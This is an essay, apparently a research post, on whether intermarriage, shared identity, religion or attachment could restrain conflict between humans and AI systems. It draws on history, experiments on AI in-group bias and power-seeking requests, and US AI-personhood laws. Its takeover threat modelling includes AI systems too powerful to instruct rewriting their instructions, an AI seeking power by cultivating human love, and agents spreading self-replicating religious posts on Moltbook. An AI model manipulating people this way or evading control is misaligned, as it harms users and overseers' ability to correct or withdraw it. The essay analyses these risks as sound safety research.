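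The Nazis said they were defining a race, but they had no physical test for it. They counted a grandparent as Jewish if that person had belonged to a Jewish religious community, which they checked in registers of births, marriages and baptisms. A woman whose parents had raised her as a Christian, and who had never entered a synagogue, could therefore be legally Jewish because of her grandparents. Baptism had once admitted converts and their families to Christian society, but the Nazis now used the records of those baptisms to identify the families as Jewish.

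In Caselli and Coleman's model, people go through the difficulty of passing once and then belong to the stronger group. The Nuremberg Laws show that a stronger group with records can later reverse this, even for the grandchildren of those who passed. A mark on the body can also serve as a record. Caselli and Coleman mention that the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides explained circumcision as a way to stop outsiders from falsely claiming to be Jews. Persecutors later used it to identify Jews who were trying to hide.

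Jews who tried to pass as non-Jews during the Second World War had to avoid being identified through official records. About 6,500 Jews went into hiding in Berlin, many with forged papers, and about 1,700 survived. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry because officials could use it to expose forged papers.

In Nazi Germany, a living non-Jewish relative gave Jews more protection than an ancestor who had converted. Most of the Jews who survived in Germany without hiding or deportation had a non-Jewish husband or wife. The government hesitated to deport them, partly because it feared how their families would react. When police in Berlin detained about 2,000 of these Jews in early 1943, their wives and other relatives protested outside, and the police released nearly all of them. Historians still disagree about whether the protest was the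 reason.

This protection was fragile because it usually ended if the non-Jewish spouse died or agreed to a divorce, much as a death could end the restraint between two royal houses. It also depended on the government still caring about that spouse's feelings. But the protection suggests that assimilation and ties are not simply two stages of the same process. A family that had assimilated completely, but had no close relatives whom the state regarded as its own people, could be more exposed than one that had intermarried recently.

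### Three questions for any merger

The stronger group does not always impose its ways on the weaker one. The descendants of England's Norman conquerors came to call themselves English, although many still spoke French as a second language into the fourteenth century. Gillingham, in *French Chivalry in 12th century Britain*, notes that the new elite kept their estates in Normandy and sent their sons to be educated in northern France until King John lost Normandy in 1204.

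The Manchus gradually adopted Chinese as their everyday language, but this did not make them Han. In the southern city of Guangzhou, even their Chinese set them apart, because they spoke the northern form their ancestors had brought from Beijing, while their neighbours spoke Cantonese.

In both countries the conquerors were a tiny minority who dealt with the conquered every day, which helps explain why they changed so much. These cases give little reason to hope that a more powerful AI would come to resemble humans in the same way, because an AI that could copy itself need not remain a minority.

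A minority can disappear into a much larger population even if most of its members marry each other. Suppose that in each generation a quarter of the people with only Norman ancestors marry English spouses, and that every couple has two children who grow up and marry. The number of people with only Norman ancestors then falls by a quarter each generation. After four generations it is 32 per cent of the original, while the number of people with both Norman and English ancestors has grown quickly.

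A rule about descent can prevent this. Banner status passed from father to child, so the children of a banner man and a Han woman were still banner people. The court could let men marry out indefinitely without shrinking the group, as long as it stopped women from doing so, which is probably one reason the ban fell mainly on women. Where the state assigns everyone to a group by such a rule, the official boundary may stay as clear as before, even after centuries of mixed marriages.

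Even without such a rule, if one side expects the other to overtake it within a few years, the promise that their great-grandchildren will be one people does nothing to solve the commitment problem. Something else would have to hold the settlement together for those four generations.

In England by 1180, undoing the merger would have been very difficult even for the stronger side, because nobody kept a register of Normans and separating the two peoples would have divided the rulers' own families. King Henry II was descended from the old English kings through his grandmother. The Nazi government in Germany, by contrast, had registers, a police force that could act on them, and leaders who did not regard Jews as kin. It could also decide how far back to trace ancestry. The Nuremberg Laws stopped at grandparents, but the SS, the Nazi elite guard, required its men to prove their ancestry back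 to 1800 and its officers to 1750.

Assimilation may even provoke an attempt to reverse it. Zolberg and Woon warn that when many outsiders cross a boundary quickly, insiders may react by making it harder to cross or by redrawing it to keep them out. It is hard to say how far this explains Nazi policy, since Jews were less than 1 per cent of Germany's population and the Nazis rose to power during an economic collapse. But the boundary between Jews and other Germans had been fading for sixty years by then, so a long period of fading doesn't guarantee that a boundary will keep fading.

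A boundary can also return because people want it to. After 1911, many Manchus took Han surnames and hid their origins. Between 1982 and 1990, when the Chinese government was treating minorities more favourably, the number of people registered as Manchu rose from 4.3 million to 9.8 million, far faster than births could explain. Their families had remembered their Manchu origins or found documents to prove them. People who merged with machines would probably leave much fuller records than these families, so a later government or AI would find it easier to sort them into separate groups again.

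## Could humans and AI systems belong to the same groups?

Humans and AI systems might form cross-cutting ties, since these don't require two peoples to merge. The Normans and the English became one people by having children together for four generations, which humans and AI systems can't do. But an American and an American-made AI could both count as American, and a nurse might come to see the AI that reads a hospital's scans as part of the ward.

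An identity shared by humans and AI systems would have to meet three conditions to restrain a conflict between them. Members of both sides must hold it, so it isn't enough for people to feel attached to a machine that doesn't share the attachment. It must divide each side, because an identity held by every human and every AI would give nobody a reason to oppose their own side. It must also change whom its members support in a dispute. Joking cousinage in Mali meets the first two conditions and, in small matters such as a land sale, the third. Many Hutu and Tutsi shared Catholicism, but it did not meet the third condition during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

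The third condition is the hardest to study, since humans and AI systems have never had a dispute as two groups. For example, AI systems might demand to own the data centres they run on. If nationality were a real cross-cutting identity, some American AI systems would side with the Americans who objected, and some Americans would support American AI systems against other humans. No one knows whether AI systems would act as one bloc in such a dispute. For now, researchers can only test narrower questions, such as whom people trust and whom AI systems agree to help.

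### Compatriots

*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (De Melo, Terada and Santos, 2019) came close to testing a cross-cutting identity directly. In the study, 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. Participants saw a face typical of one country or the other and believed they were playing either a person or a machine, but their opponent was always a simple computer program.

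When the opponent's face looked foreign, participants cooperated with supposed humans 41 per cent of the time and with machines 34 per cent. When it looked like a compatriot's, they cooperated with both about 37 per cent of the time, so a compatriot's face raised cooperation with machines by about 3 percentage points and lowered cooperation with humans by about 4. The opponent's expressions mattered more than its nationality. Participants cooperated 45 per cent of the time with faces that showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after a betrayal, compared with 29 per cent for faces that did the opposite.

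An AI's nationality seems to matter even less in a real conversation. In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026, *The persuasive power of large language models*) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot that argued against their opinion on either government surveillance or social media. The researchers introduced the chatbot as American to some participants and as Chinese to others, but used the same model for both. Before the debate, participants trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's good intentions slightly less. Yet participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the two labels.

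Those experiments concern people's side of the tie. Large language models, the AI systems on the other side, learn to write from vast amounts of text and do pick up national leanings. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that models favoured particular countries' accounts of disputed historical events. Whether models are loyal to compatriots in a dispute is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026).

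Martorell and colleagues sent 12 American and 12 Chinese models hundreds of requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's, and varied the nationality of the person asking and the person who would lose out. Both sets of models were slightly more likely to help reduce the power of someone on the American side, whereas national loyalty would have made American models more willing to help Americans against Chinese people, and Chinese models the reverse. The difference in refusals was at most 1.7 percentage points. The models seem to have no spontaneous national loyalty, at least on single requests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but a government or company might still be able to train it in.

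If an AI system were loyal to one side, it would be hard to say whether that loyalty belonged to the model or to a single copy of it. Two companies suing each other can use the same model to prepare their cases, and each copy will do its best for its own client. An American model can help a Chinese exporter bargain with an American buyer. A patriot who moves abroad is still one person with one history, whereas copies of a model have the same training and can serve opposite sides at the same time. A conflict between two countries therefore need not divide the AI systems, and whatever the copies have in common cuts across the division between the people.

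A further problem is that an instruction can affect whose answers a model adopts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told each of 12 models in a single sentence that it belonged to Group Blue. They then asked it a question and showed it the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to that answer 16.4 per cent of the time if the others were also Blue, but only 4.2 per cent if they were Green. The results were almost the same when the researchers swapped the colours.

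If one sentence can give a model an identity, another can presumably replace it. An army that captured its enemy's AI might switch the AI's side by editing a file. Loyalties developed through long training should be harder to remove, but further training could change those too.

People could use this flexibility by instructing every AI to put its human compatriots first. But while people can still write an AI's instructions, they don't much need a tie to restrain it. They would need one if AI systems became too powerful to instruct, and by then the systems might be able to rewrite that instruction themselves.

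There is slightly more evidence for loyalty to a company, at least among AI systems. In another part of the experiment, Soffer and colleagues told models which developer's family they and the other participants belonged to. The models followed a wrong majority 13.3 per cent of the time when nobody had a label, but only 6.9 per cent when the majority came from a rival family. A developer's name can therefore divide AI systems, which is part of what a cross-cutting identity must do. It is unknown whether it would also lead them to support the developer's human employees against other AI systems.

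### Teammates

The human and AI members of a team share a task, and both can affect the result. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) summarises earlier research which found that people are often less willing to cooperate with AI than with humans and more likely to exploit it. But this reluctance can be weak when people know almost nothing about their teammate except that it is an AI.

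In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) asked 500 Americans to guess whether a brief flash of dots contained more or fewer than a given number. Participants learned whether another agent had made the same guess, then divided rewards. They favoured agents who agreed with them, just as strongly when the agent was an AI as when it was a person. The researchers had predicted more discrimination against the AI. However, each participant dealt with only one kind of agent, so nobody had to choose between an AI who agreed and a human who didn't.

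In one experiment, 102 people competed in rival teams that each contained humans and robots. The players favoured their own team over the other and humans over robots, but team mattered more, so they treated robots on their own team better than humans on the opposing team. In a later experiment, the 81 players also favoured their own team, though they favoured its humans more than its robots. These experiments are the most direct evidence that a shared identity can lead people to side with a machine against other people. However, the players had little at stake, and the dispute was between two mixed teams rather than between humans and machines.

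People also seem to regard an AI teammate as a lesser member. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a game in which group members contribute to a common fund. Participants considered a teammate labelled "AI" to be trustworthy, fair and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. Most said they would not blame it for failures.

When a team of humans and AI systems behaves badly, the blame appears to fall on the humans. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people whose team had behaved badly rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 if their partner was an AI and 40.8 if it was a person. An AI that cannot owe compensation or suffer for a colleague's mistake lacks the shared liability that bound Nuer kinsmen together.

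AI systems can join a team more fully if nobody notices they are AI. Participants in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) correctly identified AI teammates only 30.8 per cent of the time and human teammates 55.8 per cent of the time. Colleagues may be loyal to an AI they believe is human, but that loyalty does not form a tie between humans and AI. It gives them no new reason to support AI systems in a dispute, and they may feel deceived when they find out.

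Time could strengthen these bonds, as it does between human colleagues, but they may weaken as AI systems become more capable. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes evidence that people accept an AI most readily while they share responsibility with it. As the AI takes over more of the job, they become less willing to adopt it and more worried about their own employment, even if they admit that it is useful. The decline is smaller when people can override the AI. If a tie depends on AI systems remaining junior partners, it would be weakest after they had gained power, when people would most need it.

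### Humanity's descendants

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds. The economist Robin Hanson likewise regards future AI systems as humanity's descendants. On this view, humans and AI are successive generations of one family, so it is a mistake to treat them as two peoples and look for a tie between them.

There are good arguments for the idea. Language models learn nearly everything from human writing, including jokes, moral vocabulary and arguments about what machines owe to people. A model can discuss Homer more fluently than most of his biological descendants can. Hanson also points out that our biological descendants will change. People in the distant future may hold values that would appal us, and parents have never been able to stop their children from replacing them. Anyone who accepts being replaced by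 human descendants with different values needs a reason to find being replaced by machines unacceptable.

Some experiments suggest that models have also inherited some consideration for people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents, systems that act and make decisions on their own, into two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose among 13 ways of splitting points between two others. The agents favoured their own group, much as people do in the classic version of this experiment. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared, though it could return if the agents were unsure that the others were human.

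But this restraint may not come from human culture. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how 77 models completed sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which companies have not yet trained to behave as assistants, praised their own group and disparaged others. They seem to have learned from human writing to favor their own group, but not which group that is. If their consideration for humans comes mainly from the later training, it depends on the companies that do this training and could disappear if those companies changed their methods.

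Knowing a culture is also different from siding with the people who created it. The Manchus adopted Chinese without becoming Han, and a common language did not protect Rwanda's Tutsi. A spy may know a country's songs and slang better than most of its citizens. Fluency in human culture would make AI systems better go-betweens, but it would help them just as much if they wanted to manipulate people.

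Shared descent doesn't reliably keep the peace even within families. Europe's royal cousins sometimes competed for the same inheritance. Moravec himself expected the machines to go their own way, like grown children, while humanity faded away. Parents might accept that outcome at the end of a long life, but it offers much less to people who are still alive and want to keep their homes and their share of the electricity.

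A culture shared by every human and every AI would also leave both sides undivided, as a single religion would if all the Blues and Greens shared it. Particular cultures might create cross-cutting ties if, for example, French-speaking AI systems felt closer to French-speaking humans than to other AI systems. But most leading models work in many languages, and there is little sign that they adopt the loyalties of each language's speakers. In the tests by Martorell and colleagues, every model refused requests more often in some languages than in others, but there was little consistency across models in which languages those were.

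### A taste for their own prose

Some evidence suggests that AI systems already favour one another, even when they aren't told which text a model wrote. For *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then chose between items, one described by a person and the other by a model, and saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often models and human raters chose the item with the model-written description. It covers only text from the two models whose descriptions the humans also judged.

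| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: humans | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The difference is very large for products and modest or absent for films. Only 13 people supplied the human ratings, so those figures are rough. The comparison with humans still matters, because if people had liked the models' descriptions as much as the models did, the models might just have been choosing better writing.

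In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the same data to test whether each model particularly liked its own text. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. A preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin owns a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on its business. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

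The models shared a taste in prose, and that taste follows the boundary between humans and AI. If each model had favoured its own prose, the AI side would have been divided by developer. Other tasks may divide the models more, since Żatuchin cites experiments in which models grading other models' answers favoured their own family by 3 to 12 points.

The models in the experiment could have preferred a certain style without any loyalty to whoever wrote the text, and a person can benefit from this bias by asking a model to write the advertisement. In the terms of Caselli and Coleman's model, the cost of passing as a member of the other group is the price of a chatbot subscription. Laurito and colleagues call this price a "gate tax" and worry that it will most disadvantage people who cannot or will not pay it. They also warn that humans as a class could gradually become worse off if AI agents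 that no outsider can hire come to do much of the economy's buying and selling.

Experiments that do tell models whom they are dealing with have had mixed results. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, models followed a wrong majority 17.4 per cent of the time when it was labelled as AI, 11.8 per cent when it was labelled as human, and 13.3 per cent when participants had no labels. The last two figures are too close to count as a real difference. The gap between AI and human majorities was less than half the gap between Blue and Green ones. An arbitrary label shared by some humans and some AI systems might therefore matter more, at least to the models, than the difference between human and AI, but no participant in this experiment had both kinds of label. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects.

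Models are more likely to refuse sensitive requests from AI agents than from people, especially requests that would shift power. When Martorell and colleagues changed the requester from a person to an AI agent, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for requests that would shift power and rose by about 40 per cent for other sensitive requests. Developers may have trained this caution into the models, and it might not persist if the models' own interests were involved. For now, the finding is evidence against the idea that AI systems naturally help one another against humans.

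### The religion on Moltbook

A religion can give its members a reason to stay loyal to people outside their own group. In early 2026, AI agents appeared to have invented a religion. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January. Humans may read it but are not supposed to post. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), it had about 2.85 million registered agents by 3 March.

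Within days of the site's launch, agents were writing sermons, testimonials and doctrinal arguments for a faith called Crustafarianism, with imagery based on crustaceans shedding their shells. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the site, found groups of religious posts with phrases such as "holy completion", "infinite context" and "eternal prompt". The analysis leaves open whether the agents coordinated by themselves, followed templates in their prompts, or did both.

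Humans could influence what the agents wrote. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that describes an agent's personality and principles in text files. One of these files, SOUL.md, includes the principle "have opinions". An owner can edit such a file or tell the agent what to post. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study of people who had agents on Moltbook, credits humans with keeping the agents' output novel as it drifted towards sameness.

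The faith also spread less than the headlines suggested. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from one AI agent to another, examined a post urging believers to recruit any agent that asked about memory, identity or purpose. The post included a command for installing the religion's files. Fewer than ten posts by other agents repeated the command, and some of the wider interest may have come from human owners who had found the website. The study concludes that probably no self-spreading idea succeeded on Moltbook, although several agents or their owners had tried to start one.

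Crustafarianism would do nothing for peace between humans and AI, even if it were sincere and popular, because its members are meant to be AI agents. It would give them one more thing in common that people lack. A religion could connect the two groups only if both humans and AI systems belonged to it and its rules bound them even when obeying meant giving something up. The oaths of Guthrum's Danes often failed to bind them in this way. An agent that refused a profitable order from its owner because its faith forbade it would give better evidence of belief than one that wrote a prayer, which takes an AI almost no effort.

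### Mutual dependence without a shared identity

Humans and AI systems could also have reasons to keep the peace without belonging to the same group. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) compares their relationship to mutualism, in which two species benefit each other, as bees and flowers do. People would rely on AI for things like memory, prediction and physical help, while AI systems would rely on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate.

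Chakraborty does not expect such a relationship to be stable by itself, since partners in nature often start to exploit each other when conditions change. The theory therefore adds governance, which includes monitoring, audits and the ability to reverse a decision. It scores coexistence as

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC,

where S is safety, U is how useful the two sides are to each other, R is how easily people can reverse what has been done, D is the freedom of AI to develop within limits, and C is the risk of conflict. The Greek letters are weights. In computer simulations, well-governed mutualism scored highly and led to almost no domination. With too little governance, one side could come to dominate, and with too much, AI could not develop. These results follow from the equations Chakraborty chose and have not yet met any data about real humans and AI systems.

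The theory assumes that each side will keep needing the other and that human institutions will still be able to enforce the rules. Both assumptions are reasonable in 2026, when AI systems cannot build power stations or mine copper without people. They are much less likely to hold for AI that far exceeds human abilities.

If AI systems were the rising group in the shared province example, the prospect of losing people's labour and permission could restrain them, as relatives on the other side would have. But relatives can't easily be replaced, whereas AI systems might build robots to do people's work. If people expected that to happen before the second year, they would again have a reason to attack first.

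## Can attachment or marriage to an AI system do what intermarriage did?

A spouse is harder to replace than a supplier of labour or electricity. Some people now describe an AI system as their partner, and a few have held weddings with one. Most of them use an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or lover over many conversations and draws on what the user has told it. Some companions come from specialised apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others are personalities that users have built up in general assistants such as ChatGPT.

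### How many people have an AI partner?

Many people have at least tried an AI companion. In early 2025, Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute reported that 19 per cent of American adults had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. Gioino (2026), in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, cites a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month.

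Far fewer people seem to have a lasting relationship with an AI. Parham (2026), in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, cites a 2024 survey by the Institute for Family Studies in which a quarter of young adults thought AI might replace human romance. In the same survey, only about 1 per cent said they already had an AI friend.

Studies of how people use chatbots also seem to conflict. A Harvard Business Review analysis of more than 12,600 uses of AI, which Parham also cites, ranked companionship and therapy first. Yet when OpenAI staff and outside economists classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages in 2025, only 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. Both results could be right, because one study ranked uses and the other counted messages. Neither measured how many people consider an AI their partner.

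Weddings are rarer still. In 2018 Akihiko Kondo, a school administrator in Tokyo, held a ceremony with a hologram of Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer. Parham describes an American, Andrea Hopf, who started a wedding-planning business after her AI companion proposed, and a website that sells a "certificate of commitment" for $15. In 2025 a woman called a Las Vegas officiant because she wanted to marry her chatbot, but the wedding had not taken place by August 2026. These ceremonies have no legal force. No jurisdiction lets people marry an AI, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay by the researchers Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola.

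### When a company changes the partner

The company that runs an AI companion can alter or withdraw it overnight. In February 2023 Replika's maker stopped its companions from having erotic conversations, shortly after Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Users compared the change to a lobotomy, and moderators of a Replika forum posted details of suicide helplines. The following month the company restored the old behaviour for users who had joined before February.

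A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Within days, OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share could have meant hundreds of thousands of people. Some described the loss as a bereavement.

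A company can end many people's attachments to an AI at once, as OpenAI's decision more or less did to everyone whose companion depended on GPT-4o. A princess's death could break the tie between two royal houses, but nobody could end every royal marriage in Europe at once. If attachments to AI ever helped keep the peace between humans and AI, that peace would depend on a few companies' decisions about which products to keep selling.

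### What marriage has that an AI companionship lacks

Five features of marriage helped it connect human groups. The table shows which of these features AI companionship has, and whether the others are missing because of nature, law or design.

| Feature of marriage | Present with an AI companion? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Children who belong to both sides | No | Nature |
| In-laws | On the human side only | Design |
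| Joint property | No | Law |
| Something each spouse can lose | Clearly so only for the human | Design, and perhaps nature |
| A partner no third party controls | No | Design and law |

The children of intermarriage turned the Normans and the English into one people, but an AI system cannot have children. A person could adopt a child and raise it with an AI companion's help, and the child might love the companion. But the child would still be human, and other AI systems would have no reason to treat it as one of their own. A developer could train a new model on a couple's conversations, but few people would accept that model as a member of their family.

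In-laws carried offers and argued for compromise in the cases Gluckman described. A human partner's family may accept an AI companion or reject one, as Kondo's relatives did when they stayed away from his wedding. The AI usually has no equivalent of a family. Companies generally keep each user's conversations private, so other copies of the same model have no information about the relationship. A company could build companions with lasting connections to other AI systems, but those systems would resemble in-laws only if they gave weight to the human partner's welfare in their decisions.

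Joint property is the feature legislators could most easily supply. An AI companion cannot own half a house, because American law does not treat AI systems as persons. Parham reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, wants to create "artificial intelligence companies", which AI systems would run and which could own assets and go to court. But a developer that could direct the companion would effectively control its half of the house, and might also inherit from thousands of lonely customers.

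It is harder to determine what an AI system could lose. Experts disagree about whether one could be conscious, and if none can, an AI system would not grieve for anyone. A system without feelings could still have goals, however, and a developer could train one to put great weight on a particular person's safety. Today's AI companions show little sign of such a commitment. The same model can profess love to thousands of users at once, so losing one of them would be a very small loss to it even if the words were sincere.

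Third parties have had some control over spouses before. The Habsburg princess who became queen of Poland sent reports home, but her family could not rewrite her character or memories, as a company can with an AI companion. Users can avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computer, but then they have the same power themselves and can reset their partner after a quarrel. An AI system that nobody could alter would be more like a spouse in this respect, but much more dangerous if its aims turned out to be bad.

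### Whom does the attachment restrain?

A royal marriage gave both rulers a relative to lose. Attachment to an AI companion restrains only the human side, as far as anyone can tell. In the example of the shared province, the older group expected 144 from attacking at once and at most 136 from peace. If the older group is humanity, and a war would destroy AI companions whose loss people count as a loss of 10, then attacking is worth only 134 and a peaceful deal becomes barely possible.

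That peace would leave people in a weaker bargaining position. Their rival would still demand 64 in the second year, whereas it would have settled for 54 if it, rather than people, had something to lose. By then people would expect only 6 from a war, compared with 16 if they had no companions to protect. A rival that knew this could press them to accept less.

One-sided attachment also divides only the human side. In a dispute, some people who loved an AI companion might argue for conceding, but no AI system would have a matching reason to argue for the humans. An AI system seeking power could therefore gain by encouraging people to fall in love with it.

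The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 is a mild example of how attachment can limit people's choices. Later that month, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used the model, sued OpenAI. According to Gioino, they allege that ChatGPT normalised his suicidal thoughts and raised the subject of suicide far more often than he did. Withdrawing a faulty model is one of the main powers people have over AI, and that power will be harder to use if many customers regard the withdrawal as a death.

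Human attachment to AI systems looks more useful while people hold most of the power. In Nazi Germany, Jews married to non-Jews had some protection because the government worried about how non-Jewish Germans would react. If AI systems turn out to have interests, people who love one may be among the first to demand that companies treat it fairly. Fair treatment might then give a capable AI system a reason to prefer the existing arrangement to conflict.

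A little evidence supports the early steps of this argument. In a 2023 survey of 300 Americans by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights, or learned parameters, of the models it had released. Its reasons included the attachment some users feel to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

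People may love a companion without asking what would be good for it. Many people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted continued access to a product, and a partner who is always available and never refuses a conversation suits the user very well. Companions are also only a small part of AI. Few people are likely to fall in love with the systems that design chips or manage power grids, which may matter more in a conflict.

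### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American legislatures are trying to settle the legal question before many people ask for recognition. AI exclusion laws deny AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties that both humans and corporations have. Some bills also explicitly mention marriage and property.

The best-known bill is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced on 23 September 2025 (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It would declare all AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from marrying a human or another AI. It would also bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Any assets an AI system generated would belong to the person responsible for it, and its owner or user would be liable for any harm it caused.

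An Ohio House committee held hearings on the bill in October and November 2025, but Parham found it still pending in August 2026. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends in December. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any substantial AI rules by then.

Four other states already have exclusion laws, all of which passed by wide margins.

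| State | Bill | House vote | Senate vote | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | 50–17 | 30–5 | March 2022 |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 | 85–5 | 47–0 | 2023 |
| Utah | HB 249 | 58–11 | 19–6 | March 2024 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 / HB 849 | 93–2 | 26–6 | April 2026 |

The Idaho figures come from the official record of *House Bill 720* (2022), and North Dakota's from the final text of *House Bill No. 1361* (2023). The Utah votes come from *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*, a report by the local broadcaster KSL. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals to have legal rights, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

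Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy records that it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026.

Tennessee legislators also considered SB 1493, a separate bill that is easy to confuse with the personhood law. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* describes the original version. According to FastDemocracy, the version that became law in May 2026 requires a report on AI by January 2027.

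Parham counts 23 bills on AI personhood since 2022. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a research report, finds that legislators introduced them in twelve states, often with nearly identical wording. The four that became law deny personhood in general. The bills that name marriage have not passed.

Missouri's *HB 1746* closely follows Ohio's text. A similar Missouri bill passed the Senate in 2026, but a House committee unanimously rejected it. Its sponsor, Joe Nicola, plans to try again in January. Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March, but Oklahoma was not among the four states with such laws when the AI Frontiers essay appeared in September.

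Republicans have led this movement, but Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, is introducing a bill of the same kind (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Another group of laws regulates the relationships themselves. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve laws required companies to tell users they were talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Most also required extra protection for minors. In October 2026 New York went further and barred chatbots from claiming a romantic or personal relationship with anyone under 18. The law also forbids flattery designed to keep children talking, with penalties for companies of up to $25,000 per violation. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports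 that it takes effect on 1 January and quotes a policy analyst's concern that some of its terms are vague. These laws could slow the growth of attachment among the young, but they generally leave adults free to form romantic attachments to chatbots.

### The sponsors' reasons and the critics' replies

Many sponsors appeal to religion. Claggett cites the doctrine of *imago dei*, that God made only humans in his image, and told Parham that humans must "always and forever" have primacy in the law. Nicola, a pastor, asked what would stop people from marrying an animal or a tree if the state let them marry a machine.

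Legislators in Idaho and Utah wrote the earliest laws mainly to stop courts and local governments from granting rights to nature, and they listed AI alongside animals and inanimate objects. By 2026 the concern was AI itself. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run AI systems for public office.

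The most practical reason to deny AI systems legal personhood is liability. In News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, Claggett argues that courts must be able to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Kalantry (2025), a law professor, warns in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that if an AI system were a legal person, its victims might be able to sue only the AI, which could have no money, while its developer escaped liability.

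But Kalantry rejects the reasoning of legislators in Idaho and Utah, who defined a person as a genetic human being but kept personhood for corporations. A narrower rule can also prevent this evasion. Kalantry notes that California forbids civil defendants from claiming in their defence that their AI acted autonomously.

Critics accept some of the sponsors' concerns but consider a general ban too broad. Shawn Bayern, a law professor whom Parham interviewed, would consider each right separately, because the case for letting an AI system open a bank account differs from the case for letting it marry. Alexander and Caviola suggest that legislators worried about AI marriage could ban that alone. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also expresses doubt that denying personhood would stop a child from growing too attached to ChatGPT.

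Rost separately objects to the bills that declare AI systems incapable of consciousness, because a vote cannot settle a scientific question. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but points out that none of the laws expires or provides for a scientific review. He suggests that each should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it.

Some business groups oppose the bills for other reasons. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce feared that Nicola's bill would hold back innovation. In *Married to the Wrong Idea*, the Consumer Choice Center warns that Ohio's ban on AI controlling digital assets could invalidate smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer such assets automatically.

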